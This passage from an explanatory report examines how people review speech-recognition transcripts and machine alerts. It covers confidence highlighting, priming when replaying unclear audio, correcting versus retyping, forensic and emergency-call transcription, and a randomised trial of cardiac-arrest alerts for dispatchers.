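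*Pisets*, the system for lectures and interviews, had more promising results. On seven Russian lecture recordings, marking about 5% of the words caught 35% of the errors, not counting missing words, while marking 5% at random would have caught 5%. Whether this is good enough depends on what the transcript is for. *Pisets* calls it very practical, and it may well be for a journalist tidying up an interview. But the same setting leaves 65% of the wrong words unmarked, which would be hard to defend in a witness statement.

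Confidence scores were more informative about whole transcripts than about single words. Kuhn and colleagues found that, for every recogniser, transcripts with lower average confidence tended to have more errors. The absolute rank correlation was between 0.42 and 0.88, while the correlation between a word's score and its correctness was only 0.27 to 0.54. An organisation might therefore benefit more from using the scores to choose which transcripts to read in full than from using them to highlight words in every transcript.

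### Thirty-six people correcting live

Kuhn and colleagues also tested the highlights with 36 students and researchers from several universities, all native German speakers. Each participant corrected three German Whisper transcripts with word error rates of 5.5% to 6.3%. Each recording played only once, and participants had to make their corrections as they listened, while the editor marked the words being spoken.

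Every participant used three versions of the editor, in varying order. One had no highlights. A second, balanced version put a wavy red underline on about 4% of the words, using thresholds between 0.70 and 0.88. The third used a threshold of 0.99, which underlined 13% to 21% of the words. Participants knew that an underlined word could be right and an unmarked word could be wrong.

The word error rate fell by 47% without highlights, 48% with balanced highlights and 45% with frequent highlights. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77). Participants left about half of the errors in the transcript whichever version they used.

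The balanced highlights affected which words people edited. The odds that a participant changed an error were 2.64 times as high if it was underlined, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.87 to 3.73. At that ratio, people who changed 40% of the unmarked errors would change about 64% of the underlined ones. With frequent highlights, the ratio was only 1.31, and the interval, 0.84 to 2.03, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

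This is a problem for the cost formula above, which assumes that people check the hundredth highlighted word as carefully as the first. A high threshold covers more errors, but the underlines seem to become less effective at directing attention. On a scale from 1 (very irritating) to 7 (very helpful), participants rated the balanced highlights 4.1 and the frequent ones 3.3. Of the sixteen people who commented on the highlighting, ten found it irritating and seven said they ignored it after a while.

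Live correction without replay is a hard test, because participants had to listen, read and type at the speed of speech and may not have had time to fix all the errors they saw. The task is realistic for live captions. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) tested the same kind of work with 75 people, as a way around the cost and scarcity of professional captioners. Live correction is much less like the work of a clerk who has ten minutes and can replay the audio. Kuhn and colleagues think the scores are too inaccurate to help that clerk either, but their user study doesn't test this.

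The recordings were also fairly clear, and the participants were used to working with text. Transcripts of emergency calls would have more errors and probably less reliable confidence scores. A professional transcriber might use the highlights better than a student, or might need them less.

### Gains on marked words, losses on the rest

A 2008 experiment by Vertanen and Kristensson suggests why highlights might direct people to errors without improving the total. In the experiment, 16 people at a university read aloud paragraphs of about 20 words. A recogniser with a word error rate of 8.5% transcribed them, and the participants clicked on every error they could find. The software corrected each error as soon as someone clicked on it, so the experiment measured how well people found errors and excluded typing time.

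Participants found 84% of the errors when the transcript had red underlines and 81% when it didn't. They took 9.7 seconds per paragraph with underlines and 9.0 without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Vertanen and Kristensson then split the errors by confidence score. Participants found 92% of the errors scoring 0.9 or less when the display visibly underlined them, and 81% without the display. Errors scoring above 0.9 had no visible underline, and participants found 71% of them with the display on and 82% with it off. The improvement on underlined errors was clearly significant (p = 0.001). The decline on the others was just as large but less certain (p = 0.085).

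Without the display, people had found both kinds of error about equally often, so the underlined errors weren't simply easier to spot. Participants seem to have taken the lack of an underline as a sign that a word was fine. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal (2026)* reports something similar for text written by language models, where marking uncertain tokens made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors.

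These figures allow a rough calculation. If marking an error makes people 11 percentage points more likely to find it, and leaving it unmarked makes them 11 points less likely, then with recall r the overall change is

11 × r − 11 × (1 − r) = 11 × (2r − 1) percentage points

At a recall of 0.5, the gains and losses cancel. At the recalls in Kuhn and colleagues' table, 0.36 to 0.64, the change would be between −3 and +3 points, which a study of 36 people could easily fail to detect. At a recall of 0.8, it would be nearly 7 points. The calculation is based on 16 people and one uncertain difference, and reviewers doing other work may react differently. Still, it fits the disappointing results well and suggests that highlighting helps only if the software marks clearly more than half of the errors.

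In earlier experiments, Suhm, Myers and Waibel (2001) found that confidence marks did not help people correct text faster. Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that the recogniser's 25% word error rate led to so many marks that people ignored them and read everything.

Burke, Amento and Isenhour (2006) shaded the words in voicemail transcripts according to confidence, and later researchers disagree about what the experiment showed. Kuhn and colleagues say that highlighting made corrections slightly more accurate at the same speed. Vertanen and Kristensson say that the shading was meant to help people skim a message and skip the doubtful words, and that the experiment did not compare shading with no shading. If they are right, the experiment is not evidence that highlighting helps.

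### Slowing down doubtful speech

The best recent result comes from a study in which people checked transcripts by ear. Nowrin and Vertanen recruited 48 people online, who read out sentences of five to ten words. Google's recogniser transcribed the sentences with an overall word error rate of 15%, and a synthetic voice read each transcript back once. The participant then said whether it matched the original sentence and, if not, where the errors were.

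The table compares the four ways of playing the result. Accuracy is the share of sentences where participants correctly said whether there was an error.

| Playback | Accuracy | Average time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed (200 words a minute) | 80% | 4.52 s |
| Everything slowed to 140 words a minute | 76% | 5.43 s |
| Only low-confidence sentences slowed | 85% | 4.85 s |
| A one-second beep before low-confidence sentences | 79% | 5.42 s |

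Slowing only the doubtful sentences worked better than slowing all of them, a statistically significant difference (85% against 76%, p = 0.002). The comparison with normal speed is more useful, because few designers would choose to slow everything. That gain was five points and could be due to chance (p = 0.1). Listening took only 7% longer, though, so even a small real gain might be worth having.

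The software slowed whole sentences, and participants knew the rule. Nowrin and Vertanen chose the threshold of 0.93 from a pilot study, in which it caught 85% of the sentences with errors and wrongly flagged 25% of the correct ones. Someone who answered "error" whenever the voice slowed down would therefore have been right 75% to 85% of the time in the pilot. Some participants may have done this. But the beep gave the same information, and people who heard it did no better than at normal speed. Perhaps the slower speech made errors easier to hear, but the difference between slowing and beeping could also be chance.

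To fix an error, a person has to locate it as well as know that the sentence contains one. Across all four conditions, participants correctly located only 49% of the errors. They found 62% of the deletions and 49% of the substitutions, but just 2% of the insertions. There weren't enough errors in each condition to show whether slowing helped people locate them.

The deletion figure is surprisingly good, probably because participants had the correct sentence in front of them and had spoken it themselves a few seconds earlier. Participants in Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment also checked their own words, although the original text disappeared once they started correcting. Kuhn and colleagues' participants heard strangers talking for three minutes and had to type the corrections as well as find the errors. A doctor who checks a note straight after dictating it is in a similar position to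 the participants in the two more encouraging experiments. A records clerk who never heard the conversation knows less than anyone in these studies, so "he has made threats tonight" will seem correct to the clerk whether the voice reads it quickly or slowly.

### Captions for people who can't hear the speaker

Some people read automatic transcripts without being able to check them by ear. In *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017) showed deaf and hard-of-hearing people videos of simulated business meetings, with captions that had a word error rate of 23.2%. They first tried 12 styles of marking uncertain words with 21 people, then tested italics, underlining and bold yellow with 107 participants.

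Participants liked the idea of confidence marks before they saw them, but after watching the videos, 86.4% ranked plain captions first. The most common complaint was that the marks distracted them while they were trying to follow both the captions and the other person's face. They also thought the marked captions contained more errors, although the error rates were the same.

Berke and colleagues measured what people preferred, and their participants couldn't correct anything. A bit more suspicion could be useful to a reviewer. In Kuhn and colleagues' study, however, highlights didn't reliably change how people rated the transcripts. The average rating was 5.9 out of 7 without highlights, 5.8 with balanced highlights and 5.4 with frequent ones, and these differences could be due to chance.

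### A transcript viewer for intelligence analysts

*Confides* (Ha, Lim and colleagues, 2024) combines many of these displays in one tool, designed during a year of regular meetings with US intelligence analysts and academic partners. A strip along the top shows the recording as a row of rectangles, one per segment. Wider rectangles represent longer segments, and more transparent ones have lower average confidence. Clicking on a rectangle plays its audio. In the transcript below, each word has an underline whose opacity depends on the word's confidence score, and pointing at the word shows the score. The analyst can replace a word with one of the recogniser's alternatives, or search for a term and see which words tend to come before and after it.

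Ha and colleagues demonstrate Confides on one of President Nixon's secret White House recordings, using two questions about the pandas that China gave the United States. The analyst searches for "pandas" and gets only two hits in an hour and a half of audio. One has a confidence of 52%, in a segment that averages 80%, and the words "pan" and "panther" appear close by. The analyst plays the audio, hears that "pan" and "panther" should also be "pandas", and corrects the text. Confides deliberately has no search-and-replace function, so that analysts will listen before they change anything.

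The analyst then wants to know when the pandas were due to arrive. "April 1st" appears twice with a confidence of 100%, and the analyst accepts the date without listening. To find out where the pandas would live, the analyst looks at a segment that names four cities with confidence scores of 93% to 100%. The grammar looks wrong, so the analyst listens to the audio and learns that the speakers had settled on the National Zoo in Washington instead. The city names were transcribed correctly, but anyone who trusted the scores and stopped there would have got the wrong answer. Amazon, whose recogniser supplies the scores, doesn't disclose how it calculates them, and Ha and colleagues warn against treating them as absolute truth.

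The demonstration shows how someone could use Confides, but it isn't a test of accuracy. Ha and colleagues did not compare analysts with and without the tool, and they left user studies to future work. The demonstration therefore doesn't show whether the underlines help analysts find more errors, or whether the 100% scores lead analysts to skip audio they should have played.

### Newer ways to choose which words to mark

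Marks seem to help only when they cover most of the errors, so a better way of finding errors could change the results. One idea is to run two recognisers and mark the words on which they disagree, which also gives the reviewer an alternative word. *Pisets* tried this with Whisper and a second recogniser, and also compared Whisper's output on the original recording with its output on a version stretched by a third. Neither kind of disagreement consistently identified errors better than Whisper's own scores, but a test on only seven recordings could have missed a modest advantage. *Pisets* uses the marks to highlight doubtful passages but didn't test them on reviewers.

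*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) checked human transcripts by comparing them with a speech recogniser's output. The recogniser used a language model built partly from the human transcript, which biased it strongly towards that transcript, so it would tend to agree unless the audio supported different words. The software sent a segment back for review if the two versions differed by at least four words and the recogniser gave every word a confidence of 0.56 or more. In a sample, about 40% of the flagged segments contained minor mistakes, which the reviewers fixed. That precision is respectable for transcripts that people had already checked, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the method missed. The method also uses confidence scores in the opposite way from usual, flagging segments for review when confidence is high.

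The error scorer by Parashar and colleagues looks more promising. At a precision of 50%, about the same as in Kuhn and colleagues' comparison, it found 62% and 69% of the wrong tokens in two collections of meetings, and 80% and 37% in two collections of dinner parties. Entropy found between 24% and 50%. These were bad recordings in which 16% to 25% of the tokens were wrong, which makes a given precision easier to reach. If the scorer reached 80% on the recordings that reviewers check, highlights might start to help, but Parashar and colleagues didn't show them to reviewers.

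Parashar and colleagues used the confidence scores to question the speaker instead. When the software detects a doubtful stretch, it quotes the words on either side and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. A language model then inserts the answer into the transcript. In simulations on meeting recordings, this removed 23% of the word errors when a synthetic voice gave the replies, and 16% when the replies came from the speakers' own close microphones. It required about five interruptions a minute, which a caller in an emergency would hardly tolerate. Parashar and colleagues also warn that the language model can insert words the speaker never said, and they recommend marking every passage it changes.

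## Checking a transcript against the recording

A reviewer who doubts a word can often replay the recording, usually with the transcript on the screen. When speech is unclear, reading a proposed wording can change what a person hears, an effect researchers call priming. Replaying the recording may therefore not be an independent check on the transcript.

### A phrase in four seconds of breathing

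The best-known example is the emergency call David Bain made in New Zealand in 1994 to report that he had found his parents and siblings murdered at home. A court convicted him of the murders a year later. The recording includes four seconds of heavy breathing, which nobody at that trial thought important.

*Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) describes how a police officer, digitising the call in preparation for a retrial in 2009, thought he heard "I shot the prick" in the breathing. Phonetics experts for the prosecution and the defence disagreed about what the sounds were, but all agreed that the officer was wrong. The judges kept the four seconds of audio from the jury, which found Bain not guilty.

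In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) used the call to find out how the officer's version might have affected a jury. They revealed the evidence to 190 participants in stages and tracked what they heard. Partway through, they randomly split the participants into two groups and suggested the incriminating phrase to only one. At the end, both groups learned the full story, including that the experts had all rejected the phrase and that the caller had gone free.

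Fraser (2011) gave the main results in a post to a linguistics mailing list. Virtually nobody in either group heard the phrase before someone suggested it. About 30% of the first group heard it afterwards, and about half of those, roughly 15% of the group, still heard it after learning that the experts had rejected it. In the second group, 14% heard the phrase at the end, although they had first encountered it in a statement that it was wrong.

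The correction worked on about half of the people who had heard the phrase, but it also introduced the phrase to people who would not otherwise have heard it. This is a problem for software that marks doubtful words, because the reviewer still reads the word along with the warning.

Participants were more likely to think the caller guilty if they heard the phrase, or if they had said at the start, before anyone mentioned murder, that they didn't trust him. These correlations don't show whether hearing the phrase made people suspicious or suspicion helped them hear it.

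Fraser and Kinoshita then tested whether a more plausible alternative would protect listeners. They played a 15-second extract to 50 students, who could replay it as often as they liked. The students first listened without any suggestion, and about a third heard "I can't breathe", which some experts at the retrial had tentatively proposed. The students then considered that phrase and "I shot the prick", half in each order.

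Nobody heard "I shot the prick" unprompted. Around half accepted it once it was on the screen, whether they saw it before or after the alternative phrase, and most of them were confident. Among the students who saw it first and accepted it, all but one changed their minds when they read the alternative. The suggestion was therefore powerful but easy to replace with another, though the replacement was not necessarily correct. The question asked only whether the caller "might have said" the phrase, so some who agreed may not have heard it distinctly.

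At first, 19 of the 50 students heard no words in the breathing. After the two suggestions, only six still heard none. This matters when a recogniser invents text over silence or noise. A reviewer who reads "thank you" and then plays two seconds of static may well hear the words faintly.

Listeners can be more likely to accept a suggested phrase if they also know the story behind a recording. In *Forensic Transcription*, Fraser describes experiments with a whispered covert recording from an Australian murder trial. A detective had transcribed part of it as "at the start we made a pact". The jury convicted the defendant, who received a thirty-year sentence, but Fraser later concluded that the sounds didn't support the phrase at all. Listeners who knew nothing about the case never heard the phrase unprompted, and suggesting it had only a weak effect. When they also heard a story like the one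 told at the trial, most of them accepted the phrase.

An operator who replays part of an emergency call also knows the story before listening. In the call about the brother, the operator has a phrase to listen for from the incorrect transcript, and the alert based on that transcript gives them a reason to expect it.

Neither set of experiments used a machine transcript, and both used recordings that were very hard to make out. Replaying clear speech should be a much better check, because it can be interpreted in fewer ways. But recognisers make many of their mistakes on unclear speech.

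### Correcting or typing from scratch

Typing a new transcript without looking at the machine's version would keep its wording from influencing the reviewer, but it takes longer and isn't always more accurate. In *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues had nine people try several methods. The group included trained transcribers, computer science students, and online workers who spoke fluent English but had no higher education. They worked on short segments of TED talks where the recogniser, among the best in a 2014 evaluation, had low confidence.

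| Method | Estimated word error rate |
|---|---|
| Machine transcript, uncorrected | 17.6% |
| Typing from scratch | 21.2% |
| Correcting the machine transcript | 13.1% |
| Correcting it with doubtful words in red | 13.4% |
| Retyping every word with the machine transcript in view | 14.4% |

Typing from scratch was the only method that gave worse results than the machine alone, largely because of the online workers. Several of the best transcribers also did better when they started from the machine's transcript. Correcting it took about half as long as typing from scratch. The differences between the last three methods could be due to chance.

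The word error rate exaggerates how badly the typists did. When Sperber and colleagues counted wrong sounds instead of wrong words, typing from scratch had an error rate of 13.3%, against 15.4% for the machine. People who misheard a word tended to write one that sounded like it. The next reviewer will find such mistakes hard to hear.

People who corrected a machine transcript left more errors when the transcript had more to begin with. The results of retyping depended less on the transcript's quality, and Sperber and colleagues expect retyping to give better results than correcting once the machine's word error rate passes 20% to 30%. Retyping forces the transcriber to deal with every word, although the machine's suggestion is still in view.

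*The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency* (Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) reports two studies in which correcting a machine transcript took longer than typing from scratch unless the transcript's word error rate was under about 30%. Gaur (2015) had already reported this limit from tests with 160 workers recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

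According to a third-party summary of Gaur's work, ten groups of 16 workers transcribed one-minute clips from TED talks. One group typed from scratch, and each of the others corrected transcripts at one of nine error rates between 15% and 55%. The worse transcripts were made by having the recogniser consider fewer candidates, so they contained errors that a recogniser really makes. Workers had to get the final word error rate below 10%, so the groups' times can be compared at a similar minimum standard of accuracy.

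The time needed peaked at an error rate of about 45% and then fell, because workers started deleting the machine's text. When the error rate was above 50%, about 43% of workers deleted large parts of the text, compared with 7% when it was below 30%. At error rates between 30% and 45%, many workers spent time on transcripts they should have discarded. According to the summary of the later paper by Gaur and colleagues, workers who had seen good transcripts were less willing to give up on bad ones. A reviewer used to a reliable recogniser might therefore be slow to discard its output from a very bad phone line.

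The 30% limit was measured with a recogniser from about ten years ago. Current ones are much more accurate on clear speech, so the limit will rarely matter for a recording like a TED talk. But if newer recognisers also produce more fluent sentences, each remaining error may take longer to find, and correction might stop saving time at a lower error rate. Testing this would require repeating the comparison with typing from scratch, which two newer measurements of correction time don't include.

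Sponholz, Weilinghoff and Schopf (2025), in *Halving transcription time*, timed a doctoral student who corrected machine transcripts of 12 German research interviews. The student needed 2 hours and 19 minutes per hour of recording. A textbook figure for typing such interviews from scratch is 5 to 10 hours per hour of recording, so correcting a machine transcript probably saves time, though how much is uncertain. The student had also conducted the interviews, and so remembered some of what people said.

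Sponholz and colleagues calculated a word error rate of 17.4% for the machine transcripts by comparing them with the student's corrected versions, so any error the student missed counted as a correct word. An organisation has the same problem if it estimates its recogniser's accuracy from the changes its reviewers make, because the recogniser appears more accurate when they check less carefully.

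Professional captioners took much longer to edit transcripts of television programmes. In *CAST*, Mishra, Bolla and colleagues (2026) had 15 captioners edit transcripts from two systems without knowing which system had produced each one. The captioners spent 254 minutes per programme hour on one system's transcripts and 222 on the other's. On a larger set of programmes, the two systems had word error rates of 7.0% and 5.4%.

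These transcripts had less than half the error rate of the German interviews, yet they took at least 60% longer to finish. Captions also need the right timing and line breaks, and television sound is full of music and effects. The two systems differed by 23% in error rate but only 13% in editing time. Halving a recogniser's errors is unlikely to halve the reviewers' work, because someone still has to listen to everything.

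### Interviews and emergency calls as evidence

When a transcript is used as evidence, one wrong word may matter more than the time saved. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley tested the speech recogniser CrisperWhisper on recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, taken from a collection of Punjabi English. The recordings were research interviews edited so that only one person spoke, so they were probably easier to transcribe than a police interview in which people interrupt each other.

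The overall error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were substitutions. Harrington and colleagues judged whether each substituted word made sense in context, whether it changed the meaning and how much it sounded like the original. In 32.4% of cases, the wrong word changed the meaning and still made sense. Of these, 63.4% sounded similar to what the speaker said.

In a 1,000-word transcript, that would mean about 103 errors, including 62 substitutions. About 20 of the substitutions would change the meaning without looking wrong, and about 13 of those 20 would also sound like the right word. Reading won't expose those 13, and a quick replay may not either, since the reviewer will hear something close to the word on the screen. Harrington and colleagues expect such errors to be the hardest for police transcribers to find, but didn't test this on transcribers.

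Audio quality makes a large difference to accuracy. Loakes found that some recent recognisers transcribed a good-quality recording about as well as the test could measure. *Written evidence (POL0002)*, which Harrington submitted to a House of Lords committee, describes a test on a recording of a band rehearsal. The recognisers transcribed the instruments as speech and left out or garbled most of what people said. In a noisy pub, one system turned "onion bhaji" into "Nicki Minaj", and another turned "dragon curry" into "drug coverage".

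The first of these mistakes would fool nobody, but a detective investigating a drug dealer could easily miss the second. People make the same kind of mistake without software. Harrington reports a case in which police thought speakers were discussing quantities of drugs when they were talking about how much they could lift in the gym. She thinks recognisers might have a role in transcribing clearer recordings, such as police interviews, provided the procedure takes account of these risks.

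Accent can matter as much as noise. *TRIDENT*, a 2025 proposal for handling emergency calls from Caribbean speakers, cites work by Madden and colleagues on Jamaican Patois. It gives a word error rate of 89% for the original recogniser and 30% after further training on Caribbean speech, compared with less than 5% for standard English. The extra training used broadcasts, but emergency calls are noisier, and callers under stress may shift towards a stronger form of the dialect.

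Even the improved figure is right at the old limit for saving time. If that limit still roughly holds, the same product could save a call centre time with one group of callers and slow it down with another, and an average error rate for all calls would not show the difference.

People can also transcribe badly damaged audio better than a recogniser can. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) simulated faults in the digital radios that police and firefighters use. People transcribed the messages better than every recogniser set-up tested, especially when the faults destroyed long bursts of data. With such audio, a reviewer who listens without the transcript may be more useful than one who corrects it, although this was not true of the online workers who transcribed TED talks.

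Errors can also affect what people think of the speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 people short videos of talks with either accurate subtitles or faulty ones from a real recogniser, chosen because it made the most errors. On a five-point scale, viewers rated delivery about half a point lower with the faulty subtitles, even though they could hear the talk. The drop was similar for an American and an Indian accent. But if a recogniser makes more errors with one accent, witnesses with that accent may make a worse impression on anyone who reads along.

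### Checking from memory

During a live exchange, nobody has time to replay the audio, so the checker has to rely on memory. This is easiest when they spoke the words themselves. In air traffic control, a speech recogniser can turn a controller's instruction into an entry on the radar display for the controller to confirm or correct. If the controller tells a pilot to descend to flight level 80 (about 8,000 feet) and the display shows 90, a controller who checks the entry should easily recognise the mistake.

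Air traffic controllers remember what they meant to say, which may differ from what they said. A controller might intend 80 but say 90. The recogniser correctly enters 90, and the controller "corrects" it to 80. The display now matches the controller's intention while the pilot flies to 90. The controller can still notice the mistake when the pilot repeats the instruction back, but only by listening to the pilot as well as checking the screen.

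People who correct a transcript of someone else's words have less information to work from. In the live captioning experiment described earlier, *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, groups working together reduced the word error rate by a third on average, from 9.3% to 6.2%. Which of four editing methods they used made no significant difference. Fifteen participants mentioned trouble following the video again after making a correction, and people can't later check from memory any speech they missed while typing.

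A call-taker falls somewhere in between. They spoke half of the conversation themselves, and their questions prompted the other half. They may not remember the caller's exact words, but they can catch the missing "no" in the call about the brother without them. The transcript will conflict with their memory if they understood at the time that he had made no threats, but it will match if the phone line kept them from hearing the "no" too.

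## Alerts from live calls and sensors, and how operators respond

Researchers have studied alerts from live emergency calls most closely for cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops beating. The chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without chest compressions and a defibrillator, according to *Race against time* (Byrsell, 2024), a thesis on Swedish dispatch centres. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to give compressions while the ambulance is on its way.

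### From a running probability to an alert

The Copenhagen software described earlier recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far, so an alert can appear at any point in the call.

Suppose a man calls about his wife. The estimated probability of cardiac arrest is 0.05 after "she fell in the kitchen", 0.30 after "she isn't answering me" and 0.65 after "she's making a snoring noise". When the dispatcher asks whether she is breathing normally and he says "not really", it rises to 0.90. With a threshold of 0.6, the alert appears when he mentions the snoring. With a threshold of 0.8, it appears only after he answers the dispatcher's question, which would probably have settled the matter without an alert. A threshold of 0.25 would give the earliest alert, but also many alerts about people who have fainted or are drunk.

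The threshold therefore determines how early the alerts come as well as how many are false. Byrsell, Claesson and Ringh (2021), in *Machine learning can support dispatchers*, describe it as a setting that makes the software more or less likely to flag a call as an arrest. On recordings of 851 Swedish calls about cardiac arrests, the software recognised 86% of the arrests and the dispatchers 84%. The software's main advantage was speed, with a median recognition time of 72 seconds against the dispatchers' 94. These figures are hard to interpret without the false alert rate at the same setting, which the recordings can't show because all 851 calls were about real arrests.

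Frequent recalculation also creates more opportunities for a false alert. A seven-minute call produces about 400 probabilities, and a single one above the threshold triggers an alert. If the recogniser mishears one sentence, the alert may appear before the next sentence clarifies the meaning. Designers could require the probability to stay high for several seconds, but this would also delay correct alerts.

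### Why four in five alerts were false

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, report how the Copenhagen software performed on 169,049 live calls in 2018 and 2019. Only 1,110 of the calls, or 0.66%, were about cardiac arrests that count for this comparison. The software had a recall of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, which gives roughly these numbers:

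| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 944 | 4,366 | 5,310 |
| No alert | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |
| Total | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

Precision is 944 / 5,310, or 17.8%. (The software flagged 5,847 calls, more than the 5,310 these rates imply, so the table is approximate.) Only 2.6% of calls without an arrest trigger a false alert, but there are about 150 calls without an arrest for every call with one.

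An alert that is wrong about four times in five can still be very informative. A random call had a 0.66% chance of being about a cardiac arrest, while a call that triggered an alert had a 17.8% chance, 27 times as high.

The dispatchers had lower recall than the software, at 77.5%, but higher precision, at 55.8%. Their specificity was 99.6%, only 2.2 percentage points above the software's. Over 168,000 calls, that gap amounts to about 680 false alarms for the dispatchers and about 4,370 for the software. For half of its alerts to be right at the same recall, the software would have needed a specificity of about 99.4%.

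### What happened when dispatchers saw the alerts

Blomberg and colleagues also ran a randomised trial during those 16 months. Whenever the software flagged an eligible call, a random number determined whether the dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic, saw the alert. The alert was a conspicuous message on the dispatcher's main screen, worded "Suspect cardiac arrest" according to MedPath's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Dispatchers who heeded the alert were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

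The table shows the results for the confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Calls with instructions for compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = .15 for recognition and P = .90 for time to recognition). The trial paper also gives the recognition rate with alerts as 93.7% in one place, which would fit a total of 316 arrests, but the discrepancy hardly affects the result.

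The trial confirmed that the software could recognise arrests in live calls, but it didn't show that dispatchers recognised more of them with its help. Some later readers have still taken it as a success. Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, write that it "further validated" the software, and quote the 93.1% and 90.5% without mentioning that the difference could be due to chance.

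### Ignored alerts, or too small a trial

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. In 22 clear cases of under-reliance, the software displayed a correct alert but the dispatcher still didn't recognise the cardiac arrest. It is less clear how many more arrests dispatchers would have missed without the alerts, because the trial was too small to measure a modest benefit.

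The trial's planned size was 712 calls, enough for a 95% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement. That figure came from an earlier study of recorded calls, in which the software recognised 84.1% of arrests and the dispatchers 72.5%, according to the evidence tables of ILCOR (2024), an international committee on resuscitation. But the trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without seeing the alert, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points.

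The starting point was high because of how the calls were selected. A call with enough clues for the software to recognise an arrest usually has enough for a trained nurse to recognise it too. The hard calls, in which neither the software nor the dispatcher recognised the arrest, were not in the trial.

The trial included 654 calls. The observed gain of 2.6 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +7 points, so the alerts may have done nothing or may have prevented most of the missed arrests. If the alerts had halved the number of missed arrests, a trial of this size would have had only about a two-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. Reliably detecting a gain of 2.6 points would require about 3,500 confirmed arrests, or about seven years of data collection at the trial's pace.

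On average, the alerts came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest on their own, so acting on them at once would have saved about that much time. But dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert when they could see it and 22 seconds after it when they couldn't. A rough calculation from the published averages gives this 2-second difference a margin of error of about 15 seconds either way, which makes a 20-second gain unlikely.

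The dispatchers therefore seem to have handled most calls much as they would have without the software. They may still have considered the alerts, since a dispatcher who saw one and then asked about the patient's breathing before deciding would also have taken some time. We can't tell from the averages whether dispatchers did this or never looked at the alert. Blomberg and colleagues also note that dispatchers could have learned from the alerts they saw and done better in calls where the alert was hidden, which would make the two groups look more alike.

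Hildt points out that no study has examined why the dispatchers didn't follow the alerts. She considers poor communication and training, distrust, the lack of an explanation and the many false alerts as possible reasons. Blomberg and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they should have trained the dispatchers more.

Training may have helped in Sweden, where dispatch centres introduced a new call-handling support system and trained their staff to use it. Byrsell reports that dispatchers then recognised 92% of the cardiac arrests that were recognisable from the call, compared with 85% under the old system. They also gave instructions for compressions in 75% of cases, up from 61%. However, the median time to send an ambulance rose from 88 to 110 seconds. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the calls or the staff may explain part of the change.

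### The false alerts that the analysis left out

The trial randomised 5,242 calls but analysed only 654. Most of the rest were false alerts, which Blomberg and colleagues excluded after checking the calls against the Danish register of cardiac arrests. They also excluded repeated calls about the same incident, calls in which someone had already started compressions, and a few other kinds of call.

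Excluding calls after randomisation can bias a trial if the treatment affects which calls drop out. That is unlikely here, because showing a message to the dispatcher doesn't change whether the patient's heart has stopped. Dispatchers can recognise an arrest only if there is one, so the main comparison had to leave out the false alerts.

But this also means the main results cover only the possible benefits of the alerts. A false alert might lead a dispatcher to send an ambulance needlessly, or to spend time ruling out an arrest while someone with a different emergency waits. The trial had 2,122 false alerts in the group where dispatchers saw them and 2,161 in the group where they didn't, far more than the 654 arrests. Comparing how dispatchers handled these two sets of calls would have shown whether false alerts did any harm.

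Blomberg and colleagues estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert. Dispatchers had sent less than a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 of the 4,283 false alerts. Sending a full response to those 1,519 as well would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. Dispatchers would also have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 that they missed with the alert on the screen and 32 that they missed with it hidden.

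That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, which many people would consider worthwhile if enough ambulances are available. The calculation also helps explain the dispatchers' behaviour. Although 17.8% of all alerts were correct, most of the correct ones were for arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway. Among the alerts that contradicted the dispatchers' own judgement, only about 54 in 1,573, or 3.4%, were correct.

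The trial also couldn't show whether alerts lead to omission errors. A dispatcher who is used to alerts might become less suspicious when none appears. The software missed about 166 arrests, but those calls couldn't enter the trial because only calls with an alert were eligible. The dispatchers also had good reason not to rely on the lack of an alert, since it could mean that the software had found nothing, that the trial was hiding the alert, or that the software was down. Downtime caused the software to miss a quarter of all calls.

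### How false alerts affect the response to true ones

People who get many false alerts may stop responding to the true ones, an effect often called alert fatigue. Operators may still consider each alert but give it less weight because they have learned that most are wrong, or they may stop looking at the alerts, in which case even a very good one won't help.

In principle, a dispatcher could combine an alert with their own judgement by multiplying odds:

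odds after the alert = odds before the alert × recall / (1 − specificity)

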